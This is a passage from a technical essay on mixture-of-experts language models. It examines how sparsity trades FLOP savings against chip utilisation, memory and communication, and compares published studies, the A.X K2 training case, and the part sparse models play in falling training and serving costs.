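Each extra parameter helps a little more than the added sparsity hurts. To match the model in the last row, the model in the first row would have to train on about 3.1 times as many tokens. The developer could probably match it with less compute by also making the first model larger, so the sparsest design saves at most about two-thirds of the FLOP. It also has to store twenty times as many parameters.

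The formula's predicted losses are more reliable than how it divides the loss among its terms. Sarkar and colleagues found that several combinations of constants fitted their runs almost equally well, and that the data determined only the exponents of D and G. They left their largest runs, with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters, out of the fit, and the typical error in predicted loss on those runs was 0.008.

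### How much more experts save

Studies of this question define "sparsity" differently. Kimi K2, which uses 8 of its 384 experts for each token, has a sparsity of 97.9% by Abnar and colleagues' definition (the share of experts that are idle), 96.9% by Sarkar and colleagues' (the share of parameters that are idle), and 48 by its developers' (all experts divided by those in use).

The first large study found that experts helped models of every size, but helped larger ones less. For *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark, de las Casas and colleagues trained 168 models at DeepMind, with up to 512 experts and 200 billion total parameters. With the best of three routing methods and 128 experts, their fitted formula predicts that a model with 1 billion active parameters will perform as well as a dense one with about 3.7 billion. The dense equivalent is about 24 billion for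 10 billion active parameters, and about 150 billion for 100 billion. The formula predicts no benefit above 937 billion active parameters with the best routing method, or above roughly 85 billion with the other two.

The figures for large models are extrapolated well beyond the tested range, and the design of the experiment may have caused the decline. Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which is very little text for a large model, and warned that the cut-off would rise with more text. Krajewski and colleagues (2024) attributed the decline partly to this fixed amount of text and partly to the fixed size of the experts. Abnar and colleagues report that Krajewski's team found mixtures of experts could beat dense models at any budget once the experts were smaller and the training time was adjusted.

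Abnar and colleagues then varied the sparsity. With a fixed number of FLOP and no limit on total parameters, sparser models always reached a lower loss. The best designs had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left enough FLOP to train on more text. With a fixed number of total parameters, as when memory is limited, loss was lowest at an intermediate sparsity, because in sparser models each token used too few parameters.

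The paper is inconsistent about how a larger budget changes the optimal sparsity. According to one section, it falls as the budget grows, but according to the summary, it rises. A fall is more plausible, because a developer who has spare compute but can't add parameters can use more of the existing ones for each token.

Two models with the same loss were also not always equally capable. The sparser one tended to do worse on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspected this was because it did less computation per token.

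*Kimi K2* measured how much compute adding experts saves when eight are kept active, using small experiments of roughly 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with 384 experts needed 1.69 times fewer FLOP than one with 64 experts, 1.39 times fewer than one with 128, and 1.15 times fewer than one with 256. Each doubling up to 256 therefore saved about 17% of the FLOP while nearly doubling the memory. A model with 512 experts reached a lower loss still, but the developers chose 384 because more experts would have complicated the infrastructure.

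| Study | Sparser design | Compared with | FLOP saving at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 128 experts, 1 billion active parameters | Dense model | 3.7-fold |
| Clark and colleagues | 128 experts, 10 billion active parameters (extrapolated) | Dense model | 2.4-fold |
| *Kimi K2* | 8 of 384 experts active | 8 of 64 active | 1.69-fold |
| *Kimi K2* | 8 of 384 experts active | 8 of 256 active | 1.15-fold |
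| Sarkar and colleagues | 2.5% of parameters active | 50% active | At most 3.1-fold |

Two later studies refined the choice. Tian and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same variables as Abnar and colleagues but also considered how much of the layer to give to shared experts. Ludziejewski and colleagues (2025) took memory into account and, according to Sarkar and colleagues' summary, found that more experts lower the loss at the same FLOP per token, but that the best number in practice is the one that fills the available memory. They also argued that a mixture of experts can use memory more efficiently than a dense model. This is possible because a mixture of experts needs fewer FLOP per token and can train on more text for the same budget.

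How a model divides its FLOP between experts and attention also matters. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, found that the best share for the experts rises with the training budget, but more slowly in sparser models. Like Abnar and colleagues, they left out communication overhead.

### When the budget is chip time

Sarkar and colleagues showed how much that omission matters. They first searched for the design with the lowest predicted loss at a fixed number of FLOP. At every budget, the best design was the sparsest one they allowed. They do not claim that this continues to 100% sparsity, because the penalties in their formula eventually outweigh the benefit of more sparsity.

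They then fixed the hardware and training time at the 32 chips and five days described above. The sparsest design, with 98.5% of its parameters idle, was supposed to use 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, but they predicted that designs with more than 96% idle would run too slowly to perform that many in five days. When they gave each design only the tokens it had time for, an intermediate sparsity had the lowest predicted loss, 0.031 below that of the sparsest design. By their formula, a model with 4 billion active and 100 billion total parameters would need about 40% more training text to lower its loss by that much.

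The utilisation figures came from a second model. The team timed matrix multiplications and data transfers of many sizes on B200s, then added up the times for each way of dividing a network among the chips. They checked the model's predictions against real runs of networks with up to 18 billion active parameters on up to 512 chips. The average error was between 9 and 13%.

In a larger search, with a budget of 256 chips for 20 days, the best design had 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion and trained on 1.42 trillion tokens. Its predicted utilisation was only 12.4%, so it performed 1.23 × 10²³ FLOP. Another design, with fewer and larger experts, performed 1.94 × 10²³ FLOP in the same time but had a higher predicted loss. Across budgets from 10 to 40 days and from 128 to 1,024 chips, the best share of idle parameters stayed between 91.5 and 96.3%, with no steady trend.

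All of these losses are predictions, and the 20-day design uses about 150 times the FLOP of the largest run behind the formula. The team therefore trained four models to test the rankings. The speeds below are utilisation relative to the fastest of the four:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share idle | G | Predicted speed | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 billion | 8.5 billion | 96.6% | 4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
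| B | 126 billion | 5.6 billion | 95.6% | 8 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| C | 66.0 billion | 8.5 billion | 87.2% | 4 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| D | 65.8 billion | 7.3 billion | 88.9% | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The predictions put the models in the right order but overestimated how slow the two sparsest would be. If the same error affected the search, the best design on real chips is sparser than the search suggested.

For most of the training, model B had a lower loss than model A after the same number of FLOP. At equal chip time, A overtook B much earlier, because the same hardware performed about 1.2 times as many FLOP on A. This supports ranking designs by chip time. The comparison does not show that an intermediate sparsity is best, since A is slightly sparser than B and differs from it mainly in having coarser experts. The team did not train the sparsest design from the five-day example, so the gain of 0.031 is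 untested.

The optimum also depends on software. Sarkar and colleagues used a standard training program with many of its newer speed-ups switched off, and they expect the best expert size to change as the program improves. A developer with faster communication software would lose less speed to sparsity and could use more experts.

### Why sparser models slow the chips down

One cause is that each expert receives fewer tokens at a time:

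**tokens per expert = tokens processed together × experts per token ÷ number of experts**

Suppose a group of chips processes 8,192 tokens together and sends each one to two experts. Each expert gets 512 tokens on average if there are 32 experts, but only 32 tokens if there are 512. A chip has to read an expert's weights from memory in either case, but with 512 experts it does a sixteenth as much arithmetic with them. According to Sarkar and colleagues, treating all this work as one large multiplication can overestimate the speed by up to a factor of ten.

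Memory also limits how sparse a model can be. The parameters and gradients of *Kimi K2* took about 6 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter and four per gradient. Those of a dense model with the same number of active parameters would take about 0.2 terabytes. The developers spread Kimi K2 over groups of 256 GPUs, and each GPU held about 30 gigabytes of parameters and other training state. The remaining memory could not hold all the activations needed for the backward pass, so the developers recalculated some, compressed others to 8 bits and moved the rest to CPU memory.

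When a model does not fit on one group of chips, developers often put successive layers on different chips. The chips then work like an assembly line, and the later stages are idle until the first tokens reach them. In the simplest arrangement, this waiting adds

**extra time = (number of stages − 1) ÷ number of small batches**

as a share of the computing time. With eight stages and 32 small batches, the wait adds 22%. With only eight batches, it adds 88%. Sarkar and colleagues recommend at least four small batches per stage. In their tests, the way of dividing a model among the chips changed its utilisation by up to 3.1 times, so a slow sparse model may need a better layout rather than fewer experts.

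The third cause is communication between the chips that hold the experts. The traffic is proportional to the number of experts per token times the length of the list of numbers sent to each expert. For Kimi K2, that is 8 × 7,168 = 57,344 numbers per token per layer in each direction. Kimi K3 uses more experts per token but sends each one a shorter list, so its traffic per layer is the same.

How far the data travels between chips matters as much as how much of it there is. In the machines Amazon used, the links among the eight chips in each machine are many times faster than the network between machines. Utilisation rose as Sarkar and colleagues spread the experts over up to eight chips and fell when they spread them over sixteen, which sent some of the traffic over the slower network.

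In *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*, Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026) simulated four recent mixtures of experts, including Kimi K3, reading 4,096 tokens on 32 GPUs. The chips spent 90 to 96% of the time waiting for communication. This is an extreme estimate, and it applies to finished models in use, not models in training. The simulator also adds no overlap between computing and communication where the recorded workload has none, whereas DeepSeek, as described earlier, ran most of its transfers during computation. The comparison between layouts is more useful. Splitting each matrix over 16 chips took about four times as long as splitting it over two and spreading the experts over 16 groups.

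### A worked case: A.X K2

The Korean company SK Telecom designed its A.X K2 model for a fixed amount of hardware, 512 B200s for about 70 days (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). That is 512 × 70 × 24 = 860,160 chip-hours, or about $5.8 million at the September 2026 rent of $6.75 per chip-hour. At their 16-bit peak speed, the chips could have performed 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

The model has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 8.2 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took 6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × (8.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of useful arithmetic. That is 23% of the hardware's 16-bit peak, or about 12% of its peak for the 8-bit numbers that SK Telecom used.

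Part of the gap arises because the team chose to save memory by discarding every layer's activations and recalculating them in the backward pass. This adds a second forward pass, so the chips performed about 8 FLOP per active parameter and token instead of 6. The utilisation formula doesn't count the repeated work. But discarding the activations freed enough memory for each chip to process four passages at a time, which was faster overall.

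SK Telecom began with the available FLOP and used the scaling laws of Tian and colleagues to set a target for total parameters. The previous model, A.X K1, had 192 experts per layer. The team raised this to 256 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so 64 more in each of 60 layers added roughly 169 billion parameters without increasing the FLOP per token. The team's choice of 256 also suited the hardware because it is a power of two, which divides evenly among chips and among the blocks in which they multiply.

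Using 384 experts, as Kimi K2 does, would have added 338 billion parameters, making the model about 50% larger. According to the scaling law in *Kimi K2*, this would have cut the FLOP needed to reach the same loss by 13%. That estimate is rough because the law comes from much smaller models trained with a different method.

The team also used few active parameters for the amount of text. A.X K2 trained on about 250 tokens per active parameter, while the Amazon search considered no more than 150. SK Telecom explains that it put the finished model's speed ahead of the lowest loss for the training budget. A developer who expects many users may sensibly do the same instead of choosing the best design for training alone.

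SK Telecom's layout closely follows the rules in the Amazon study. The team spread the experts over the eight chips in each machine, so tokens never crossed the slower network between machines to reach an expert. The B200's larger memory let the team cut the pipeline from 16 stages to eight.

A.X K2 was trained on less text than A.X K1 but did better, by more than 30 percentage points on some tests. This does not show that 256 was the right number of experts, because the team also improved the data and changed the design of attention, and it did not report full-size runs with other numbers of experts.

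### The price of idle memory

For each parameter, SK Telecom kept a 32-bit copy, a 32-bit gradient and two 16-bit running averages, or 12 bytes. About 655 billion of A.X K2's parameters are idle for any one token, so storing them took 7.9 trillion bytes. A B200 has about 179 billion bytes of usable memory, so the idle parameters needed as much memory as 44 of the 512 chips have, not counting the working copies.

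This memory is expensive. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips. Its share of the selling price is smaller, because the price also includes the chip maker's profit. But a comparison that counts only FLOP still leaves out the chip's largest component cost.

How much this matters depends on whether a developer has spare memory. On A.X K2's cluster, the idle parameters took less than a tenth of the memory, and the team would have paid for those chips anyway to get the FLOP. At the same 12 bytes per parameter, a model with 477 billion total parameters would fill all the memory on the 32 chips in the Amazon example, leaving no room for activations. To train a larger model, a developer would have to rent more chips just to hold the experts.

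### Signs of a bad choice

Low utilisation is the easiest warning sign to check, because it can be calculated from the active parameters, tokens, chips and days. The right comparison is with a less sparse design on the same chips at the same precision. The 12% in the Amazon search and the 35% for DeepSeek-V3 come from different chips and software, so we can learn little about sparsity by comparing them. If utilisation is low, it makes sense to try other layouts before removing experts.

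Unbalanced experts are a second sign. Sarkar and colleagues call an expert starved if it receives less than 5% of the tokens that an even split would give it. In their four largest fitting runs, the number of starved experts fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there. The busiest expert also needs checking. SK Telecom found that an extra loss term alone left the busiest experts too far above the average, so it also adjusted the experts' scores directly.

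A saving quoted only in FLOP should also raise doubts. Chip time depends on utilisation too:

**chip-hours, sparser ÷ denser = (FLOP, sparser ÷ denser) ÷ (utilisation, sparser ÷ denser)**

Suppose a developer with A.X K2's hardware moves from 256 to 384 experts and cuts the FLOP by 13%. If utilisation falls from 23% to 20%, the run takes just as long as before, and the model needs 50% more memory.

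## Checking whether sparsity lowers the total bill

A developer who saves chip time by making a model sparser can keep the money or spend it on a better model. Sparsity can therefore lower the cost of a given quality while the developer's bill still rises. The bill changes as follows:

**new bill ÷ old bill = growth in effective compute ÷ (efficiency gain × gain in FLOP per dollar)**

A model's effective compute is the amount of compute the old design would have needed to match it. If a new design is 2.5 times as efficient and chip prices stay the same, a developer pays 40% of the old bill to match the last model, but four times the old bill to train one with ten times the effective compute.

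### How long a saving lasts

Kimi reports that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, while Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. If a developer used such a gain to cut its bill to 40% and then let spending grow at that rate, the bill would return to its old level in ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.5 = 0.73 years, or about nine months. A twofold gain would be offset in less than seven months. To keep improving its models at the frontier's pace without a rising bill, a developer would need an extra 3.5-fold gain every year.

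Kimi K3's developers do not seem to have used any of the efficiency gain to reduce training compute. K3 has 3.2 times K2's active parameters, so training it on the same amount of text would take 3.2 times the arithmetic. With the 2.5-fold efficiency gain, K3 would have 3.2 × 2.5 = 8 times K2's effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the efficiency gain supplies 44% of that increase and the extra arithmetic 56%. Sparsity accounts for less than 44%, because the 2.5-fold gain also includes changes to attention, data and training methods.

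SK Telecom fixed the number of chips and training days for A.X K2 before choosing the number of experts, so adding experts could improve the model but not reduce the bill.

Rising bills are not enough to establish that sparsity encouraged spending, because that would require knowing what developers would have spent with only dense models. Spending might have grown about as much without sparsity, since the leading companies' revenue and access to credit have also grown quickly.

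### What experts save on their own

To measure the saving at a given quality, a study has to change only the experts. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports such a test on tiny dense and sparse networks that did equal arithmetic for each token. With 48 active units in a feed-forward layer, perplexity was 302.2 for the dense network and 298.9 for the sparse one, an improvement of 1.1%. With 12 active units, the improvement was 0.5%. The paper acknowledges that nobody would use dense layers this narrow in practice, and networks that predict text so badly are a weak guide to large ones.

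*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian and colleagues, 2025), whose scaling laws SK Telecom used, reports a much larger gain. Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion total and 0.855 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on a trillion tokens each. The sparse run took about 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP and the dense run 3.7 × 10²². The two models did about equally well on standard tests, so sparsity cut training compute about sevenfold. However, the sparse model stores nearly three times as many parameters.

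*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) criticizes comparisons of this kind for leaving out the memory that idle experts occupy. Comparisons at equal compute have a different weakness, since the sparse model may have nearly 100 times as many parameters and need more training data. The study therefore held total parameters, compute and data equal, and found that sparse models could still outperform dense ones if they used a suitable share of their parameters for each token.

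All of these savings are measured in FLOP. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports chip time for 100 pairs of sparse and dense models, matched by active size, languages and length of training. The median sparse model took 1.17 times as many GPU-hours as its dense partner with 4 experts, 1.44 times with 16, and 1.69 times with 32. Average utilisation fell from 35.7% for the dense models to 22.0% for the sparse models with 32 experts. If the 1.69-fold increase applied to the sparse model of Tian and colleagues, its sevenfold saving would shrink to about fourfold.

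The researchers had not tuned their software for speed, so better engineering should reduce the penalty. Sun and Waleffe (2026), in *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration*, reduced it at Nvidia by changing the order of the layers. They put larger pools of experts in a few layers, instead of one pool after every attention layer, and filled the gaps with more attention and ordinary feed-forward layers. This meant data travelled between chips less often. At 31.5 billion total parameters, the new arrangement used a third fewer GPU-hours than a standard mixture of experts with the same total and active parameters, and its loss was no worse.

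### Why developers adopted sparse models

Developers kept training dense models despite the high cost. Google had already built two sparse models, the Switch Transformer and GLaM, when it trained PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022. According to its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta chose a dense design over a mixture of experts to make training as stable as possible. Epoch AI estimates that the largest version cost about $50 million to train, so a cheaper design could have saved Meta a lot of money.

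*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, compares two models for a small team with eight H100s: a dense model with 14 billion parameters and a sparse one with 30 billion, 3 billion of them active. The sparse model needs less computation per token and has more capacity. The dense model needs less memory, trains more stably, and works with standard GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that must be modified to work on the sparse model.

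Meta switched to mixtures of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025. In its announcement, the company described them as more efficient to train and use, and as giving higher quality for a fixed training budget. A company that plans around a fixed budget intends to use the saving for a better model.

DeepSeek-V2, a sparse model from May 2024, has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them per token. According to its technical report, each trillion tokens of training took 172,800 GPU-hours, compared with 300,600 for the company's earlier dense model of 67 billion parameters. Active parameters fell 3.2-fold, but GPU-hours fell only 1.7-fold (42.5%). V2 was also the better model, so the reduction in GPU-hours at equal quality was larger. Its maximum generation speed was 5.8 times that of the dense model, according to the same report, partly because V2 stores less data about earlier tokens.

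Other developers also gave reasons for using sparse models that concern both training and use. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) describes a sparse model that was about as good as the earlier Gemini 1.0 Ultra but took much less compute to train and was cheaper to serve. OpenAI released two sparse open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. The larger has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active. OpenAI plainly had use in mind when it stored most of that model's parameters at about 4 bits each, so that the model would run on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

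Labs may well have moved to sparse models to make serving cheaper, rather than training. Serving takes a third as many FLOP per token as training, so it overtakes pretraining in total compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 44 trillion. DeepSeek published its traffic for one day in February 2025, when V3 and the reasoning model R1, which has the same design, received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The system had stored results for 342 billion of the input tokens, which left 434 billion input and output tokens to process. At that rate, serving would overtake pretraining in 102 days.

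Company spending provides mixed evidence. In 2024 OpenAI spent more than three times as much on serving models as on final training runs. Z.ai, which also builds sparse models, spent less than half as much on serving as on final training runs in the first half of 2025, though it may have expected many more users.

Developers' training choices are stronger evidence that they care about the cost of running a model. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that a dense model gets the lowest loss for its training compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times this much text per parameter, to save compute in reinforcement learning and deployment. Developers who do this use extra compute in training to get a model that takes less compute to run.

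Newer chips also make sparse models easier to serve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and the links between chips, which sparse models rely on heavily.

Using fewer active parameters makes a model cheaper both to train and to serve, so we cannot tell from developers' statements which saving mattered more. Training cost was clearly one motive. Serving cost was probably at least as important for companies with many users. Despite both savings, Meta did not adopt sparse models until it was willing to accept the risk of unstable routing.

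The public record is also missing some of the most important models. Anthropic has not disclosed the architecture of its Claude models, and OpenAI has withheld the designs of its leading models since GPT-4. Google has described several Gemini models as sparse without giving their total or active parameter counts. Most of what outsiders know about sparsity at large scale comes from open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

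### Other ways to cut the cost

An earlier study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They trained small models with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements, including a better optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), reduced compute by less than a factor of two.

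Savings measured separately do not simply multiply when the improvements are combined. In one study, the improvements tested should together have given a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. A developer who multiplies the published savings from sparse experts, better data and a new optimiser will therefore probably overestimate the total saving.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the long-run gain to two changes that help more at larger scale. They estimate that moving from LSTMs to the transformer, the attention-based design behind current language models, gave a 352-fold gain at 2023 compute levels, and that the better balance between model size and amount of training text from the Chinchilla study gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Everything else multiplied the gain by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The 352-fold estimate is a long extrapolation, because their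 largest model had only 29 million parameters.

They did not test mixtures of experts but took a twofold gain from other studies. On a logarithmic scale, that gain is 8.5% of the 3,360-fold total (ln 2 ÷ ln 3,360), or 7% of the 22,000-fold estimate. Both shares are probably slightly too high because they don't allow for overlap with other improvements.

The true gain may also depend on scale, though researchers disagree about whether it grows or shrinks as models get larger. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which experts provide a 1.1-fold gain in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. A fourfold gain would raise their share of the total to about 16%. But the DeepMind study of routed models found that the advantage shrank as models grew, at least with a fixed amount of text.

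Even a lasting twofold advantage over dense models would be a one-time gain, which can postpone the rise in training bills by some months but not stop it. Gundlach and colleagues show how the choice of baseline can make such a gain look like continuing progress. If developers train ever larger sparse models, efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale. Relative to a dense transformer with a training run of the same size, the advantage stays at twofold.

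Data may have contributed more than experts. Patel and Han combined training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with text collections from each year, and trained small models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their latest recipe, OLMo 2, is dense, so experts contributed nothing to the gain from recipes. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may help large models less, because large models also have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

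| Change | Reported gain | How far the figure applies |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 2-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' estimate from other studies |
| Better data | 12-fold | Patel and Han, 2019–2025, small models |
| Better data | Up to 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' estimate from other studies |
| Better way of splitting text into tokens | 1.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' estimate from other studies |
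| Better optimiser | Under 2-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small models |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | Up to 2-fold | Peak chip speed, with no reduction in FLOP |

Distillation can save even more at one stage of training. Alibaba's Qwen3 Technical Report (2025) reports that training a small model with guidance from a larger one took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. But someone must first pay to train the larger model, so distillation helps leading companies less than it helps those following them.

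Patel and Han think mixtures of experts and sparse attention mainly let developers use more compute, by easing limits on memory, communication and training time that would otherwise stop models from growing. They consider efficiency the wrong measure for these designs. If they are right, sparsity makes it worthwhile to spend very large sums on training.

Estimates of the combined yearly gain from all algorithms vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates between roughly threefold and fourfold, while the forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* has an estimate of 60-fold in its title. If the gain were threefold and chips delivered 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, the cost of training a model of fixed quality would fall about 4.5-fold a year. But frontier developers' training costs have risen 3.5-fold a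 year because developers used the gains to train much better models.

### Recent gains at OpenAI and DeepSeek

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's pretrained models on a fixed sample of its own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

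Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. He also notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and changed how it split text into tokens during that period, which could affect the comparison. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the research and spare compute it had accumulated all at once.

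Sparser models could have contributed to the improvement, but the loss figures are not enough to tell whether they did. OpenAI did not publish the models' architectures, and a larger training run may lower the loss as easily as a more efficient one.

DeepSeek's costs are better documented. The company reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about $294,000 of rented chip time, or 5% of V3's published training cost. With only 37 billion active parameters, the model could generate its practice attempts cheaply. But starting from a finished V3 saved far more, and DeepSeek published no comparable run on a dense model, so R1's low cost doesn't measure how much sparsity saves.

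### The falling price of a given score

Prices for users have fallen much faster than training efficiency has improved. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On a test of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

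Prices fell fastest just after a score first became possible, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall would come from lower profit margins.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. To reduce the effect of profit margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can serve. They then adjusted for falling hardware prices and attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. They mention mixtures of experts and distillation as possible reasons prices fell faster for stronger models, but did not measure the effect of either.

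A rough calculation suggests that sparsity could explain only a small part of the fall in price. A 13-fold yearly fall compounds to about 370,000-fold over five years. If sellers switched from dense to sparse models once in that time and passed on a twofold saving, sparsity would account for 5% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. A 3.5-fold saving, which the Switch Transformer achieved in FLOP over T5-Large, would account for 10%. Further increases in sparsity would raise this share, but the extra memory and communication that experts need would reduce it.

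Lower prices have widened access to existing capabilities. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. Consumer GPUs have little memory, so fitting a good model on one depends more on having few total parameters and storing them at low precision than on activating only a small share of them.

A user's total bill may not fall even when the price of reaching a given score does. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compiled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year. Without that adjustment, the price of the same model fell only about 10% a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.
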